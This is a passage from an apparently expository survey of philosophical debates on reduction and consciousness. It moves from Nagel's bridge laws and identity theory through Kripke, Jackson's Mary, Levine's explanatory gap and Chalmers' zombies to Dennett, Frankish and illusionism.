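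Experiments on gases give pV = NkT, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. The two formulas agree if the mean kinetic energy of a molecule is 3/2 kT. At 300 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that energy moves at a little over 500 metres a second.

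The four steps use only mechanics and do not yield the gas law. To derive it, we also need a bridge law, the statement that temperature corresponds to mean kinetic energy. Nagel allowed that such a statement might be a convention, a claim about meaning or a factual discovery.

We can explain why the bridge law for temperature holds. A gas with a higher temperature pushes harder on its container and warms cooler things it touches. Faster molecules hit the walls harder, and when they collide with slower ones they pass on energy until their average energies are equal. So mean kinetic energy does what temperature does in a gas. This explanation is a functional analysis followed by a discovery, as with the gene.

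Nagel's model doesn't require any of this. It allows a bridge law stating only that a certain brain process always comes with pain, which a philosopher like Broad could also accept. Someone might therefore reduce psychology to neuroscience in Nagel's sense without explaining why the brain process hurts. Sticker makes the related point that neither of the theories connected by a bridge law can explain that law. For temperature, our idea of what temperature does supplies the missing explanation, but it is not obvious that anything similar does so for pain.

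The model is also too strict in one way, because many of the laws that scientists have reduced are not exactly true. Galileo held that falling bodies gain speed at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory the rate increases slightly as they approach the Earth. We can deduce from Newton's theory only that Galileo was nearly right. Most later versions of the model allow for such approximation.

### Pain as a brain process

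Ullin Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed a simpler way to connect pain and the brain. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place suggested that having a sensation might be a brain process in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. "Lightning" and "electrical discharge" don't mean the same thing, and people talked about lightning long before they knew what it was. So our ability to describe our sensations without knowing anything about brains is no objection to the theory.

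Someone who has stared at a bright light may see a green after-image, although nothing in the brain is green. Place answered that there is no green object inside the person, and that people who report such an image are saying they are having the kind of experience they normally have when they look at something green. He thought it was a mistake to treat a description of how things look as a description of pictures on a screen in the head.

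Smart added an argument from simplicity in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). If sensations are something additional to brain processes, there must be basic laws linking the two. Such laws would be very strange, because they would concern arrangements of perhaps billions of nerve cells, while the basic laws we know concern simple things such as particles. If sensations are brain processes, we need no such laws. Broad could no longer cite chemistry for other examples of such laws, so the argument was stronger in 1959 than it would have been in 1925.

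Smart still had to explain how we recognise a sensation if we are unaware of its physical features. He proposed that when we report an orange after-image, we mean that something is going on in us that is like what goes on when we really see an orange. This leaves open whether what is going on is physical. But it also leaves open how the two are alike, and the obvious answer is that they feel alike.

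Hendry gives another reason to be careful with the analogy. Before chemists identified water as H₂O, they broke known weights of it into hydrogen and oxygen, weighed the gases, and recombined them to get almost the same weight of water. Nobody has broken a pain into parts and recombined them. This is a reason to wait for evidence, but not a reason to think the identity is false.

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam placed the mind in a scheme that divides the world into six levels: social groups, multicellular living things, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. A theory about one level reduces a theory about the level above if it explains everything the higher theory explains and describes the parts of the things the higher theory is about. If each level reduces to the one below, everything reduces to particle physics. They regarded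 this as an unproven hypothesis supported by past successes such as explaining the chemical bond.

Such a chain of reductions can explain only what the higher theories describe. If psychologists describe only how injured animals behave, a complete reduction of psychology would explain that behaviour but not why injuries hurt.

### Octopuses, money and large molecules

Nine years later, Putnam himself raised a famous problem for reductionism. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), he argued that if pain is one particular kind of brain process, then every creature that can feel pain must be capable of that process. Human and octopus brains evolved separately and are built very differently, but an octopus can presumably feel pain, or at least hunger. Putnam thought it very unlikely that scientists would find one physical state common to all hungry animals. He proposed instead that pain is a functional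 state, which different physical states can realize in different creatures. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

Jerry Fodor turned this into a general argument about science in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economics has laws about money, which may consist of coins, banknotes, strings of shells or marks on a cheque. These share no interesting physical property, so a bridge law for money would have to link it to an endless list of unrelated things. Fodor argued that such a list could not appear in a law of physics. He concluded that the laws of economics cannot be reduced to laws of physics, and he expected the same of psychology.

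This is a good objection to Nagel's model as an account of how all the sciences fit together, though even temperature has more than one realisation. Radiation in otherwise empty space can have a temperature, with no molecules present whose energy we could average. Physicists explain temperature differently in gases and in radiation, and that doesn't make either explanation worse.

The same is true of money. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event. Someone who knew what the shells were made of, how people passed them around and what they expected in return could work out that the shells were money, and nothing about them would be left to explain. We can reductively explain each kind of money separately because we can say what money does.

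If pain is whatever performs a certain function, neuroscientists can explain how it works in humans and then separately in octopuses, so multiple realizability gives them more to explain but doesn't make explanation impossible. If pain is more than its function, something about it remains to be explained, but that is already true when we consider only human brains. Putnam's argument counts against the claim that all pain is one kind of brain process, and Fodor's counts against the reduction of psychological laws, but neither shows that experience is irreducible.

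The physicist Philip Anderson raised a different difficulty in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that we could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. His first example was ammonia, which Broad had often used. In an ammonia molecule the nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms, and it flips from side to side tens of billions of times a second. Averaged over the flips, the molecule favours neither side, and neither do the laws. A sugar molecule is too large to flip like this, so it stays left-handed or right-handed, although the laws governing it favour neither. Still larger systems, such as crystals and magnets, are usually lopsided in a similar way.

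Anderson thought that new principles appear in this way at each level of size and complexity, and that discovering them takes as much imagination as particle physics does. He concluded that psychology is not just applied biology, nor biology just applied chemistry. But he was describing weak emergence. Physicists who had only studied single particles probably wouldn't have predicted magnets, but once they have seen a magnet, they can explain in terms of its atoms why it points one way. We have always known about pain, and the dispute is about whether even a complete account of the brain would explain it.

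## The arguments that physical explanation leaves out experience, 1972–1996

From the 1970s on, several philosophers argued that Place and Smart's earlier comparison of pain with lightning fails, because physics leaves out nothing about lightning but does leave out how pain feels. Thomas Nagel concluded only that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, whereas Frank Jackson concluded that physicalism is false.

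### Kripke on heat and pain

The logician Saul Kripke made his case in lectures that he published in 1972 and reissued as a book, *Naming and Necessity*, in 1980. He first argued that an identity can be necessary even if people have to discover it. People had to find out that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but Twain could not have failed to be Clemens.

Kripke called a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. The name "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but the description "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because Franklin invented bifocals but might never have invented anything, and then the description would not have fitted him.

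His main example was the theory that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, which are thin nerve fibres that respond to injury. He admitted that he knew almost nothing about C-fibres, and he thought the argument would work equally well for any other physical state:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid. Nothing that is a pain could have been something other than a pain.
2. So if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could ever occur without the other.
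3. It seems that either could occur without the other.
4. The same seems true of heat and the motion of molecules, but there we can explain the appearance away. We are really imagining moving molecules that nobody feels as hot, or a feeling of heat that something else causes.
5. We cannot explain it away like this for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.
6. So unless we can explain the appearance in some other way, pain is not C-fibre stimulation.

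Kripke also put the point in terms of what God would have to do. To create heat, God needs only to set molecules moving, since a fire is hot even if nobody feels it. Making creatures that feel the heat is a separate task. To create C-fibre stimulation, God needs only to make creatures with working C-fibres, but it seems he would have to do something more to make them feel it as pain, rather than as a tickle or nothing at all. If he does have to do more, pain and C-fibre stimulation are not the same thing.

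If the argument works, it refutes physicalism, because physicalism implies that the facts about pain follow necessarily from the physical facts. The argument is not directly about explanation. Kripke did not think he had quite proved his conclusion, and wrote that the failure of the usual moves "is, of course, no proof that no moves are available".

Some physicalists reject step 1. David Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, treated pain as whatever state plays a certain causal role. On this view, the state that is pain in us might have existed without being pain, just as Franklin might have existed without inventing bifocals. Kripke thought this absurd because it implies that someone's current headache could have existed without being a sensation. Lewis denied that his theory ignored how pain feels, because he thought being in pain and feeling pain are the same thing.

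Other physicalists accept step 1 and look for a different way to explain the appearance in step 3. Kripke rules out only the explanation that works for heat. We think about pain through having felt it and about C-fibres through physiology, and this difference might make one thing look like two. Broad had already said something similar about thoughts and brain events, and philosophers have since developed the idea into theories of "phenomenal concepts". Kripke's lasting achievement was to rule out the easier reply that pain merely happens to be a brain process and might have existed without it.

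### Thomas Nagel's bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel complained that every reductionist has a favourite analogy from science and that none of these analogies helps explain experience. His own example was the bat, whose senses are very unlike ours. Most bats find their way by shrieking at high frequencies and detecting the echoes, which their brains use to determine the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things. Nagel assumed that there is something it is like to perceive the world in this way.

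He could imagine catching insects in his mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic. But this would tell him what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, and he wanted to know what it is like for the bat. Nor did he think that studying the bat's nervous system would tell him, although human scientists can learn as much as they like about it. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Only creatures that can take up the right point of view can fully understand what an experience is like.
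2. Creatures with very different points of view can all understand a physical fact.
3. When scientists reduce something, they leave the human point of view behind. A Martian who cannot see could understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because our theory treats the way lightning looks as an effect on human observers and not as part of the lightning.
4. We cannot set aside how an experience feels in the same way, because the feeling is what we want to explain.
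5. So the reductions that have worked elsewhere give us no idea how an experience could be a physical process.

Nagel used "point of view" to mean a type that many individuals can share, so his argument does not depend on experience being private. One person can often know what another's experience is like, but this is harder the less alike they are. He thought, for example, that he had no access to the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth.

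Nagel said it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. He compared us to an ancient Greek who is told that matter is energy but has no theory that would let him understand how this could be so. He thought we might even have good evidence for physicalism without understanding how it could be true. In his example, someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. That person has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but has no idea how. Nagel concluded that we lack an explanation and cannot yet imagine what one would be like, but he did not claim that there could never be one.

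Nagel also suggested that progress could come from looking for concepts that describe experience to creatures who cannot have it. One might begin by trying to explain to people blind from birth what seeing is like. He expected to get further with the structure of perception than with comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet", but he expected that some of the experience could not be conveyed. In an edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* published fifty years later, Nagel (2024) complained that some readers took him to have put consciousness beyond the reach of science. He believes that science must expand to include it.

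One objection to Nagel's argument is that being unable to understand a fact from a certain point of view may be a limitation of the person, not a feature of the fact. If a bat's experience is a process in its brain, the bat knows that process by undergoing it and we know the same process by studying it, so we would expect to be unable to know it in the bat's way. Nagel could accept this, since he was asking how one process could be knowable in both ways, but it means that the bat is no evidence against physicalism. Jackson similarly objected that physicalism makes no special claims about how much human beings can imagine.

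### Mary

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) wanted an argument whose premises as many people as possible would accept. He first imagined a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time, even after someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded. Fred says the two groups differ in colour as much as yellow differs from blue. Tests show that his eyes separate two bands of red light that ours do not. Jackson argued that we could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour looks like. He added that if surgeons then gave the rest of us eyes like Fred's, people would say they were finally going to find out.

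Jackson's more famous example uses ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who specialises in vision. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

1. Before she leaves, Mary has all the physical information about colour vision, including what every brain state does.
2. When she leaves, she learns something about the world and about people's visual experience.
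3. So she did not know everything before.
4. So some information is not physical information, and physicalism is false.

Mary is in the same position as Broad's archangel, which Broad used to argue that smells are emergent. Jackson instead concluded that physicalism is false, which follows only if any fact Mary cannot deduce from the physical facts is not itself physical. Many physicalists reject this assumption and say that she learns an old fact in a new way, as someone who knows all about Samuel Clemens might on hearing about Mark Twain. If they are right, Mary's story still shows that nobody can explain experience by deducing it from physics, but not that experience is anything beyond the physical.

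Another reply is that Mary learns no fact at all. Laurence Nemirow suggested this in 1980 in a review of a book by Thomas Nagel, and Lewis developed it in 1983. On their view, knowing what it is like to see red is a set of abilities, such as imagining and recognising red. Similarly, someone can read every book about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle, and we do not conclude that the books left out a fact.

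The ability reply has two problems. Someone looking at a particular shade of red knows what it looks like, but a minute later may be unable to imagine it exactly or tell it from a neighbouring shade. So people seem able to know what an experience is like without having these abilities. Jackson raised the other problem in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986). Suppose that after Mary leaves the room she hears a lecture on scepticism about other minds, and begins to doubt whether other people's experiences of red are like hers. She may change her mind several times while her abilities stay the same, so she is wondering about other people and not about her own abilities. Jackson's argument is a good reply to Nemirow and Lewis, but it does not help against those who say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way.

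Jackson later gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he accepted that Mary's new knowledge has an entirely physical cause. Light from the tomato affects her eyes and then her brain, and leaves a memory. He proposed that our beliefs should not go beyond what is needed to explain how we came to hold them. If physical events alone explain Mary's new belief about red, she should not take it to be about something non-physical. He concluded that a person who knew enough physics could deduce what red is like, even though it seems otherwise.

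Jackson also tried to explain why seeing seems to give us information about something non-physical. We usually have to put together a lot of information to find out how things are related or what they do, for example that a drug slows a disease. Jackson thought that seeing gives us this kind of information all at once, as easily as we see that a ball is round. So the information seems to be about some simple inner quality, and since physics mentions no such quality, we take it to be about something non-physical.

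Jackson's change of mind counts most against his own earlier position. In 1982 he held that the feel of an experience makes no difference to the physical world, so he could not easily say how Mary's brain came to register it. This difficulty is less of a problem for someone who thinks experience affects the brain. Jackson also never showed how the deduction would go. He argued that there must be one, and used the theory that experiences are representations to say what it would be about.

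### Levine's explanatory gap

In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), Joseph Levine agreed with Kripke on an important point, that we can explain why heat is the motion of molecules but cannot do the same for pain. He thought Kripke had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

1. Before scientists knew what heat is, people thought of it as whatever does certain things, such as making mercury expand.
2. Physics shows how moving molecules do these things, so it leaves nothing about heat unexplained.
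3. People think of pain partly as whatever does certain things, such as making us avoid injury, but also as something that feels a certain way.
4. The firing of C-fibres may explain what pain does. But nothing about it fits the feel of pain better than it would fit some other feeling.
5. So even if pain is the firing of C-fibres, this does not explain why it feels as it does.

Levine agreed that physics doesn't explain why heat feels warm either, but said this is the same problem, because the warm feeling is an experience.

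Levine thought that a physicalist could answer Kripke by insisting that pain without C-fibres is impossible, however easily we imagine it, so he did not claim to have refuted physicalism. On his account, we can imagine it because we do not see why the two go together. His argument therefore shows that we lack an explanation. To show that we could never have one, it would also need the premise that nothing we could discover about C-fibres would help. Levine seems to have believed this, but he did not argue for it as fully as Chalmers later did.

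Levine still thought that the gap was a serious problem for physicalists. One objection is that physicists accept some facts without explanation, such as the strength of gravity, so the link between C-fibres and pain may not need one either. Levine answered that gravity's strength is a basic fact about everything, whereas experience appears only in highly organised things such as animals, and physicalism implies that there are no brute facts at that level. Smart had made much the same point against dualism when he said that basic laws about billions of nerve cells would be very strange. Levine used it against physicalists like Smart, who cannot explain the connection either.

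The gap also makes it hard to find out what pain is, even for someone who is sure that it is physical. Suppose we meet aliens who behave as if they feel pain but have hydraulic nervous systems, with valves that open where our C-fibres would fire. Perhaps pain is the firing of C-fibres, and the aliens feel no pain. Or perhaps pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of valves. Everything we know about human beings fits both theories. To choose between them, we would need to know why the firing of C-fibres hurts. Putnam's octopuses raise the same question, which matters in practice to anyone who wants to know which animals suffer.

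Defining pain by its function doesn't avoid the difficulty. Ned Block had pointed out that the population of China could, in principle, organise itself to function like a mind in pain, with each person doing the job of some component. It is far from obvious that the nation as a whole would then feel pain. Functionalists can reply that we are bad at imagining such a thing, but that doesn't answer Levine's question of why that organisation should feel like anything. Levine admitted he had no exact account of what makes something intelligible, so people who see no gap can still say he is asking for too much. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since moved towards strong emergentism.

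### Chalmers on structure and function

Levine's argument leaves room for a future theory to close the gap. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that no theory of the kind physics provides could do so, whatever scientists discover. He later set the argument out in numbered steps in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002):

1. A physical account can explain only structure and function, that is, how things are arranged and what they do.
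2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain experience.
3. So no physical account can explain experience.

Step 1 is a claim about all of physics. A physicist who gives an electron's mass and charge is describing how it moves and how it affects other things. From enough facts like these we can deduce surprising things, such as how a traffic jam forms or how a living cell works, but these are only more facts about arrangement and behaviour. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new laws for how they change, and Chalmers expected later theories to do the same.

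Step 2 is the hard problem again. Chalmers illustrated it with a theory that Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990. They suggested that consciousness depends on groups of brain cells that fire together between 35 and 75 times a second, which might be how the brain combines the colour of an object with its shape. Chalmers argued that if they were right, we would know how the brain combines information but not why doing so comes with any experience. He made the same objection to proposals that bring in chaos theory or quantum mechanics.

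He thought neuroscience could help us understand experience. If we know how the visual system tells colours apart, we may explain why orange looks more like red than like blue. But this explains how experiences relate to one another, and assumes that they exist.

People have often compared this argument with vitalism, the belief that no physical account could explain life. Chalmers replied that vitalists doubted whether any mechanism could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, and their doubts disappeared when biologists found the mechanisms. He accepted that brain mechanisms can do everything a conscious person does, but doubted that this explains why the person feels anything. It is hard to see how finding more mechanisms would remove that doubt.

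If both premises are true, consciousness cannot be explained reductively, but it does not follow that physicalism is false. To show that, we would also need the premise, which Chalmers added in 2002, that whatever we cannot physically explain is not physical. People who think pain is identical with a brain process reject this premise. Chalmers proposed that basic laws connect experience with the brain. He compared this to nineteenth-century physicists accepting electric charge as basic when mechanics failed to explain electricity.

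Some philosophers also reject the premise in step 2, because they think experience only seems to be more than a set of functions. If step 1 is true, physics may describe only what matter does, not what it is like in itself. Some philosophers have looked for experience in what physics leaves out.

### Zombies

In this debate a zombie is a creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience at all. It walks, talks and complains of toothache, and there is nothing it is like to be one. Keith Campbell and Robert Kirk used such creatures against physicalism in the early 1970s, and Chalmers made them famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). His argument has three premises:

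1. Zombies are conceivable. We find no contradiction in a world physically identical to ours where nobody has any experience.
2. If such a world is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, experience is not physical.
4. So experience is not physical, and physicalism is false.

Nobody in the debate believes zombies exist, and Chalmers thinks our world's laws of nature rule them out. "Possible" here means that a zombie world could have existed, perhaps with different laws, or that God could have made one. Step 3 then follows from the definition of physicalism.

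Most of the dispute is about step 2. Kripke had shown that we can conceive of things that are not possible. We can conceive that water is not H₂O, since people once had no idea what it was, but if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. Chalmers replied that here we are conceiving of something possible but describing it wrongly. There could have been a world where the clear liquid in the rivers was some other substance, which philosophers call XYZ.

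We can consider a world whose rivers contain XYZ in two ways. If we suppose that it is the actual world and our chemists have been mistaken, then water is XYZ, and "water is not H₂O" is true of that world. If we accept that our water is H₂O and treat the other world as a way things might have been, then its rivers contain something that only looks like water, and the sentence is false of it. Chalmers proposed that whenever we can coherently conceive of something, there is a possible world of which it is true when we consider that world as actual.

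We can conceive of a world where something other than H2O looks like water, but this doesn't threaten chemistry's account of water, because looking like water is different from being water. Kripke had pointed out, however, that whatever feels like pain is pain. So a world that lacks experience when we suppose it is actual also lacks it when we treat it as merely possible. Chalmers concluded that if zombies are coherently conceivable, there could have been a world with our physics and no experience. He allowed one exception, that the zombie world might match ours in everything physics describes but differ in some hidden nature of matter. This would rescue a view close to panpsychism, but not ordinary physicalism.

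Chalmers's principle fits heat and water well. A physicalist can say that it fails for experience, and that a zombie world is impossible even though it contains no contradiction. Chalmers called this a "strong necessity" and objected that we know of no other examples, and that physicalists therefore seem to believe in it only to save their theory. This objection is reasonable, but all the examples that support his principle are cases where nothing about experience is in dispute, and the two sides disagree about whether experience is different.

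Others doubt step 1. For more than three centuries people could apparently conceive that Fermat's Last Theorem was false, but since the theorem is true, their idea contained a contradiction that nobody had yet found. The idea of a zombie might contain one too. Chalmers agreed that what matters is what we could conceive after perfect reasoning, but he thought even perfect reasoning would find no contradiction in zombies, because a physical description gives only structure and function. So his case for zombies depends heavily on his argument about structure, and people who reject that argument have little reason to trust their apparent ability to imagine zombies.

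Jackson noted in 1982 that Kirk, who had helped to introduce zombies, already had doubts about them. Daniel Dennett has argued that people who say they can imagine zombies do not try hard enough. They picture something a little dull or mechanical, but a zombie would be exactly as lively as the person it copies. It would write poems about its grief and insist that it was not a zombie. A zombie copy of Chalmers would also have written *The Conscious Mind*, because the same physical processes would cause its behavior.

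A zombie would say that it is conscious just as we do, which suggests that our experiences are not the reason we say we have them. This should worry anyone who relies on zombies. Chalmers replied that we know about our experience by having it, as a zombie does not, rather than by listening to what we say. Even so, it is odd that everything people say about consciousness would have been the same without it. This is a reason to suspect that the idea of a zombie is less clear than it looks, though it is not a contradiction.

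In his recent work, Thomas Nagel takes a middle position. He sees no contradiction in the idea of zombies but suspects they are impossible, because our concepts of mind and body may describe a single thing incompletely. He compares mind and body to the pressure and temperature of a gas, which seemed separate until physicists traced both to the energy of the molecules. He does not expect anyone to explain experience by molecules in this way, but hopes for a theory in which an experience and its brain process are two sides of something we do not yet have a concept for.

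### McGinn's closed minds

Colin McGinn (1989) believed that there is an explanation of experience and that human beings will never have it. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He argued that our minds are closed to whatever connects experience with the brain:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains experience. Otherwise experience would be a miracle.
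2. When we look inward, we are aware of our experiences but not of how they depend on the brain.
3. When we look at the brain, we find only things in space, and the concepts that we invent to explain what we find there are about more things of the same kind.
4. We have no other way to form the concept that we need.
5. So the property exists, but we cannot grasp it.

McGinn thought that complete knowledge of the brain would include the missing property, and that anyone who had this knowledge could see why the brain produces experience. His claim therefore differs from explanatory irreducibility, although he thought that humans cannot acquire this knowledge. He also concluded that there is no deep philosophical problem about mind and body, because the connection is as natural as any other and the mystery comes from our own limitations. If his argument succeeds, it shows that humans cannot explain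 the connection, but it does not support dualism or strong emergence.

Step 3 is the weakest. Physicists have invented concepts, such as the quantum state, that are very unlike anything they can see. McGinn could reply that they needed these concepts to explain things they could see, such as instrument readings, and that nothing we see in the brain requires us to mention experience. But we know about experience from our own case, and we can use that knowledge to construct theories, as Thomas Nagel hopes we will. McGinn would have to show that no concept we could ever form would connect the brain and experience, which is difficult to show about concepts nobody has formed yet.

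Chalmers raised a different objection to McGinn. If physical accounts give only structure and function, and these are not enough for experience, then a cleverer mind could not explain experience with the same kind of account either. The missing property would have to be something other than structure and function, so McGinn's view would no longer be ordinary physicalism. McGinn can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting one of Chalmers's premises.

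The idea that the problem is insoluble is still popular, though not always for McGinn's reasons. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One* (2026), Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, calls the problem a "known unknowable". He imagines strapping on a tail fin and learning to echolocate to find out what it is like to be a dolphin, but points out that only a dolphin has the full experience of being one. Since nothing can be both a human and a dolphin, he argues, solving the hard problem would break the law of logic that a thing is what it is.

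Shermer argues that no mind of any kind could solve the hard problem, whereas McGinn's argument depends on the limits of human minds. But Shermer's argument is about what it would take to have a dolphin's experience, and the hard problem is to explain why dolphins have any experience. A doctor doesn't need to break her own leg to explain why a broken leg prevents someone from walking. The hard problem also arises for our own headaches, even though we already know what those are like.

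## The reply that explaining functions explains experience, 1988 to the present

Chalmers argued that a physical account can explain only how things are arranged and what they do, and that explaining these is not enough to explain experience. Strong reductionists reject the second claim because they think experience has a functional analysis, as the gene does. They admit that experience doesn't seem to have one. We seem to know our experiences directly, we can't describe their qualities to someone who has never had them, and we can easily imagine a person who behaves as we do but has different experiences or none. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, strong reductionists have to say that experience is not what it appears to be.

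### What workspace theorists say about feeling

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace account in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later developed it. They start from the fact that the brain does many jobs at once, and that much of what one part does is unavailable to the rest. Someone with a stone in their shoe may shift their weight off it without noticing. According to workspace theorists, the signal from the foot becomes conscious when it enters a network that makes it available to many mental systems at once. The walker can then say where it hurts, remember it later and decide to stop.

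The reasoning has the same three lines as the argument about the gene:

1. A conscious state is a state that is available to a wide range of a person's mental systems.
2. The states available in this way are the ones in a certain network in the brain.
3. Therefore a conscious state is a state in that network.

Neuroscientists have been testing versions of line 2. Suppose they confirm it, and the walker still asks why a signal in the network is felt. Workspace theorists answer that being conscious means being available in this way. In their view, the walker is like someone who accepts that DNA transmits traits but still asks how it is a gene.

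The argument therefore depends on line 1, which no experiment on the network could establish, because a dualist who believes that a basic law connects the network with experience would expect the same results. Line 1 is also not obvious in the way that the analysis of the gene is. A company's accounts may be available to every department, which can discuss, store and act on them, but hardly anyone thinks that the company experiences them. Workspace theorists can say that a company is not organised in the right way, but then they need to say what the right way is and why anything organised that way would have experiences.

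Other strong reductionists replace line 1 with different claims. Representational theorists say a conscious state is one that represents features of the world, such as the redness of an apple, in a form ready for use in thought. Higher-order theorists say it is a state that the person represents themselves as being in. The walker can ask all of them the same question, so strong reductionists need a reason to think the question is confused.

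### Dennett's coffee tasters

Daniel Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) examines "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee. Dennett thought the word implied that these qualities are private, impossible to describe, directly known to the person who has them, and independent of how that person reacts to them. He argued that nothing in us fits that description.

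In one of his examples, two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, have both stopped enjoying the coffee they used to love. Chase says it tastes the same as ever, but he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says he would still like the old taste, but his taste buds have changed and the coffee no longer tastes like that to him.

Each man seems to be reporting something he knows directly, but either could be wrong. The taste may have changed so slowly that Chase didn't notice, and Sanborn may have forgotten how the coffee used to taste. They can't find out by tasting the coffee more carefully. A physiologist who examined their tongues and brains might be able to tell, but then the physiologist would know something about Chase's qualia that Chase does not. If even the physiologist could not tell, Dennett doubted that there was any fact to know.

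He also doubted that we can separate a taste from our reaction to it. Most people dislike their first sip of beer, and those who come to enjoy it rarely say they now like the same horrible taste.

The tasters' story is a good reason to doubt that people know their own experiences infallibly. But both men are comparing today's coffee with a memory, and people often misremember things that are real. A believer in qualia can accept the whole story and still say that the coffee tastes some way to Chase today. Dennett's argument counts against a particular description of qualia that the hard problem doesn't depend on.

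In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett attacked the idea of a "Cartesian theatre", a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner spectator. He argued that once some part of the brain has detected a colour, no other part needs to look at it again. He compared our view of our own minds to a computer screen, where people can move files between folders although nothing inside the machine looks like a folder. But he held that nobody in the brain is looking at the screen, and that the illusion consists of what we believe about ourselves and what we are inclined to say.

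### Illusionism

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) turned this into a general position. He began by asking what we should do if someone appeared to move objects by thought alone. We could revise physics to include psychic forces, or we could look for a known force, such as electromagnetism, that gives people this power. We could also suspect a trick and try to find out how it works.

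Frankish takes the last approach to experience. He thinks introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of our mental states, representing complicated physical processes as simple inner feels that do not exist. He therefore replaces the hard problem with the "illusion problem", which is to explain why our experiences seem to have feels and why the illusion is so convincing. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that evolution favoured the illusion because creatures that have it take more interest in their own lives.

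Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They think pains really do have a feel, but that we are wrong to think it is private or impossible to describe. Frankish doubts this view is stable. He asks what is left of the feel without such features, other than whatever in the brain makes us believe in feels. He thinks most reductive theories of experience are illusionist, though their proponents don't admit it. For example, a workspace theorist may explain well why the walker insists that the stone hurts, and then mistake this for an explanation of the pain itself.

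In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers agrees with Frankish about this, although he thinks illusionism is false. The hard problem requires only that there is something it is like to be us, not that experience is private or non-physical. Anyone who wants to dissolve the problem by calling something an illusion therefore has to deny that there is something it is like to be us.

Strong reductionists who don't want to deny that experience exists can reply that nobody has shown that our ordinary idea of pain rules out a functional analysis. This is fair, since philosophers disagree about what is part of the meaning of almost any word. But it leaves these reductionists, like the workspace theorists, with an analysis that many people who understand it don't accept.

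### Whether seeming to feel is feeling

Many people think illusionism refutes itself. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but it is hard to see how someone could seem to themselves to be in pain without being in pain. John Searle wrote in 1997 that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality", and Kripke's argument about pain depends on the same idea.

Frankish replies that "seem" has two meanings here. If seeming to have a green experience means having an experience that feels green, then it involves a feeling. Illusionists mean that the brain represents itself as having such an experience, and a representation need not have the quality it represents, just as the word "green" can be printed in black. Chalmers accepts that this makes illusionism coherent. He points out that people believe they see the whole scene before them in rich detail, when they take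 in much less. Their mistake is a false belief, and it doesn't require an extra, detailed experience.

So the objection fails as a proof of contradiction. Chalmers has a simpler one:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

An illusionist can answer that the theory predicts we will find step 1 obvious, whether or not it is true. Chalmers agrees that it predicts this, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not his finding step 1 obvious. The illusionist doesn't accept that as evidence, and neither can persuade the other.

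We discover most illusions by checking in another way, for example by taking a bent-looking stick out of the water. We cannot check our own pains like this. Frankish infers that we might be wrong about them, and since felt qualities fit so badly with everything else we know, he concludes that we probably are. Someone who is more certain of their toothache than of any theory about what fits with the rest of our knowledge can reasonably draw the opposite conclusion. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to critics, Frankish recommends distrusting the intuition that felt qualities are real for now and seeing whether illusionist research succeeds. To succeed, illusionists would have to explain how states that nobody feels could make it seem so vividly that somebody feels them, and he agrees that they haven't yet done so.

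### Explaining why people believe in experience

Illusionists also argue that our belief in experience would be untrustworthy even if we could not give it up. Their argument relies on what Chalmers calls the meta-problem, which is to explain why we think consciousness is hard to explain. Saying "I can't see how pain could be physical" is behaviour, and Chalmers expects brain processes to explain it like any other behaviour.

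In *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Iris Berent proposes part of an explanation. According to Berent, people tend to think of knowledge as separate from the body, but of a person's essence as in the body. Seeing colours seems to involve the body, because it involves the eyes. So people expect Mary's first sight of red to change her more than anything she learned in her room, whatever the truth about experience.

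Chalmers sets out the illusionists' argument in this way:

1. We can correctly explain why people believe they are conscious without relying on their being conscious.
2. If we can explain a belief without relying on what it is about, the belief is unjustified.
3. So people are not justified in believing that they are conscious.

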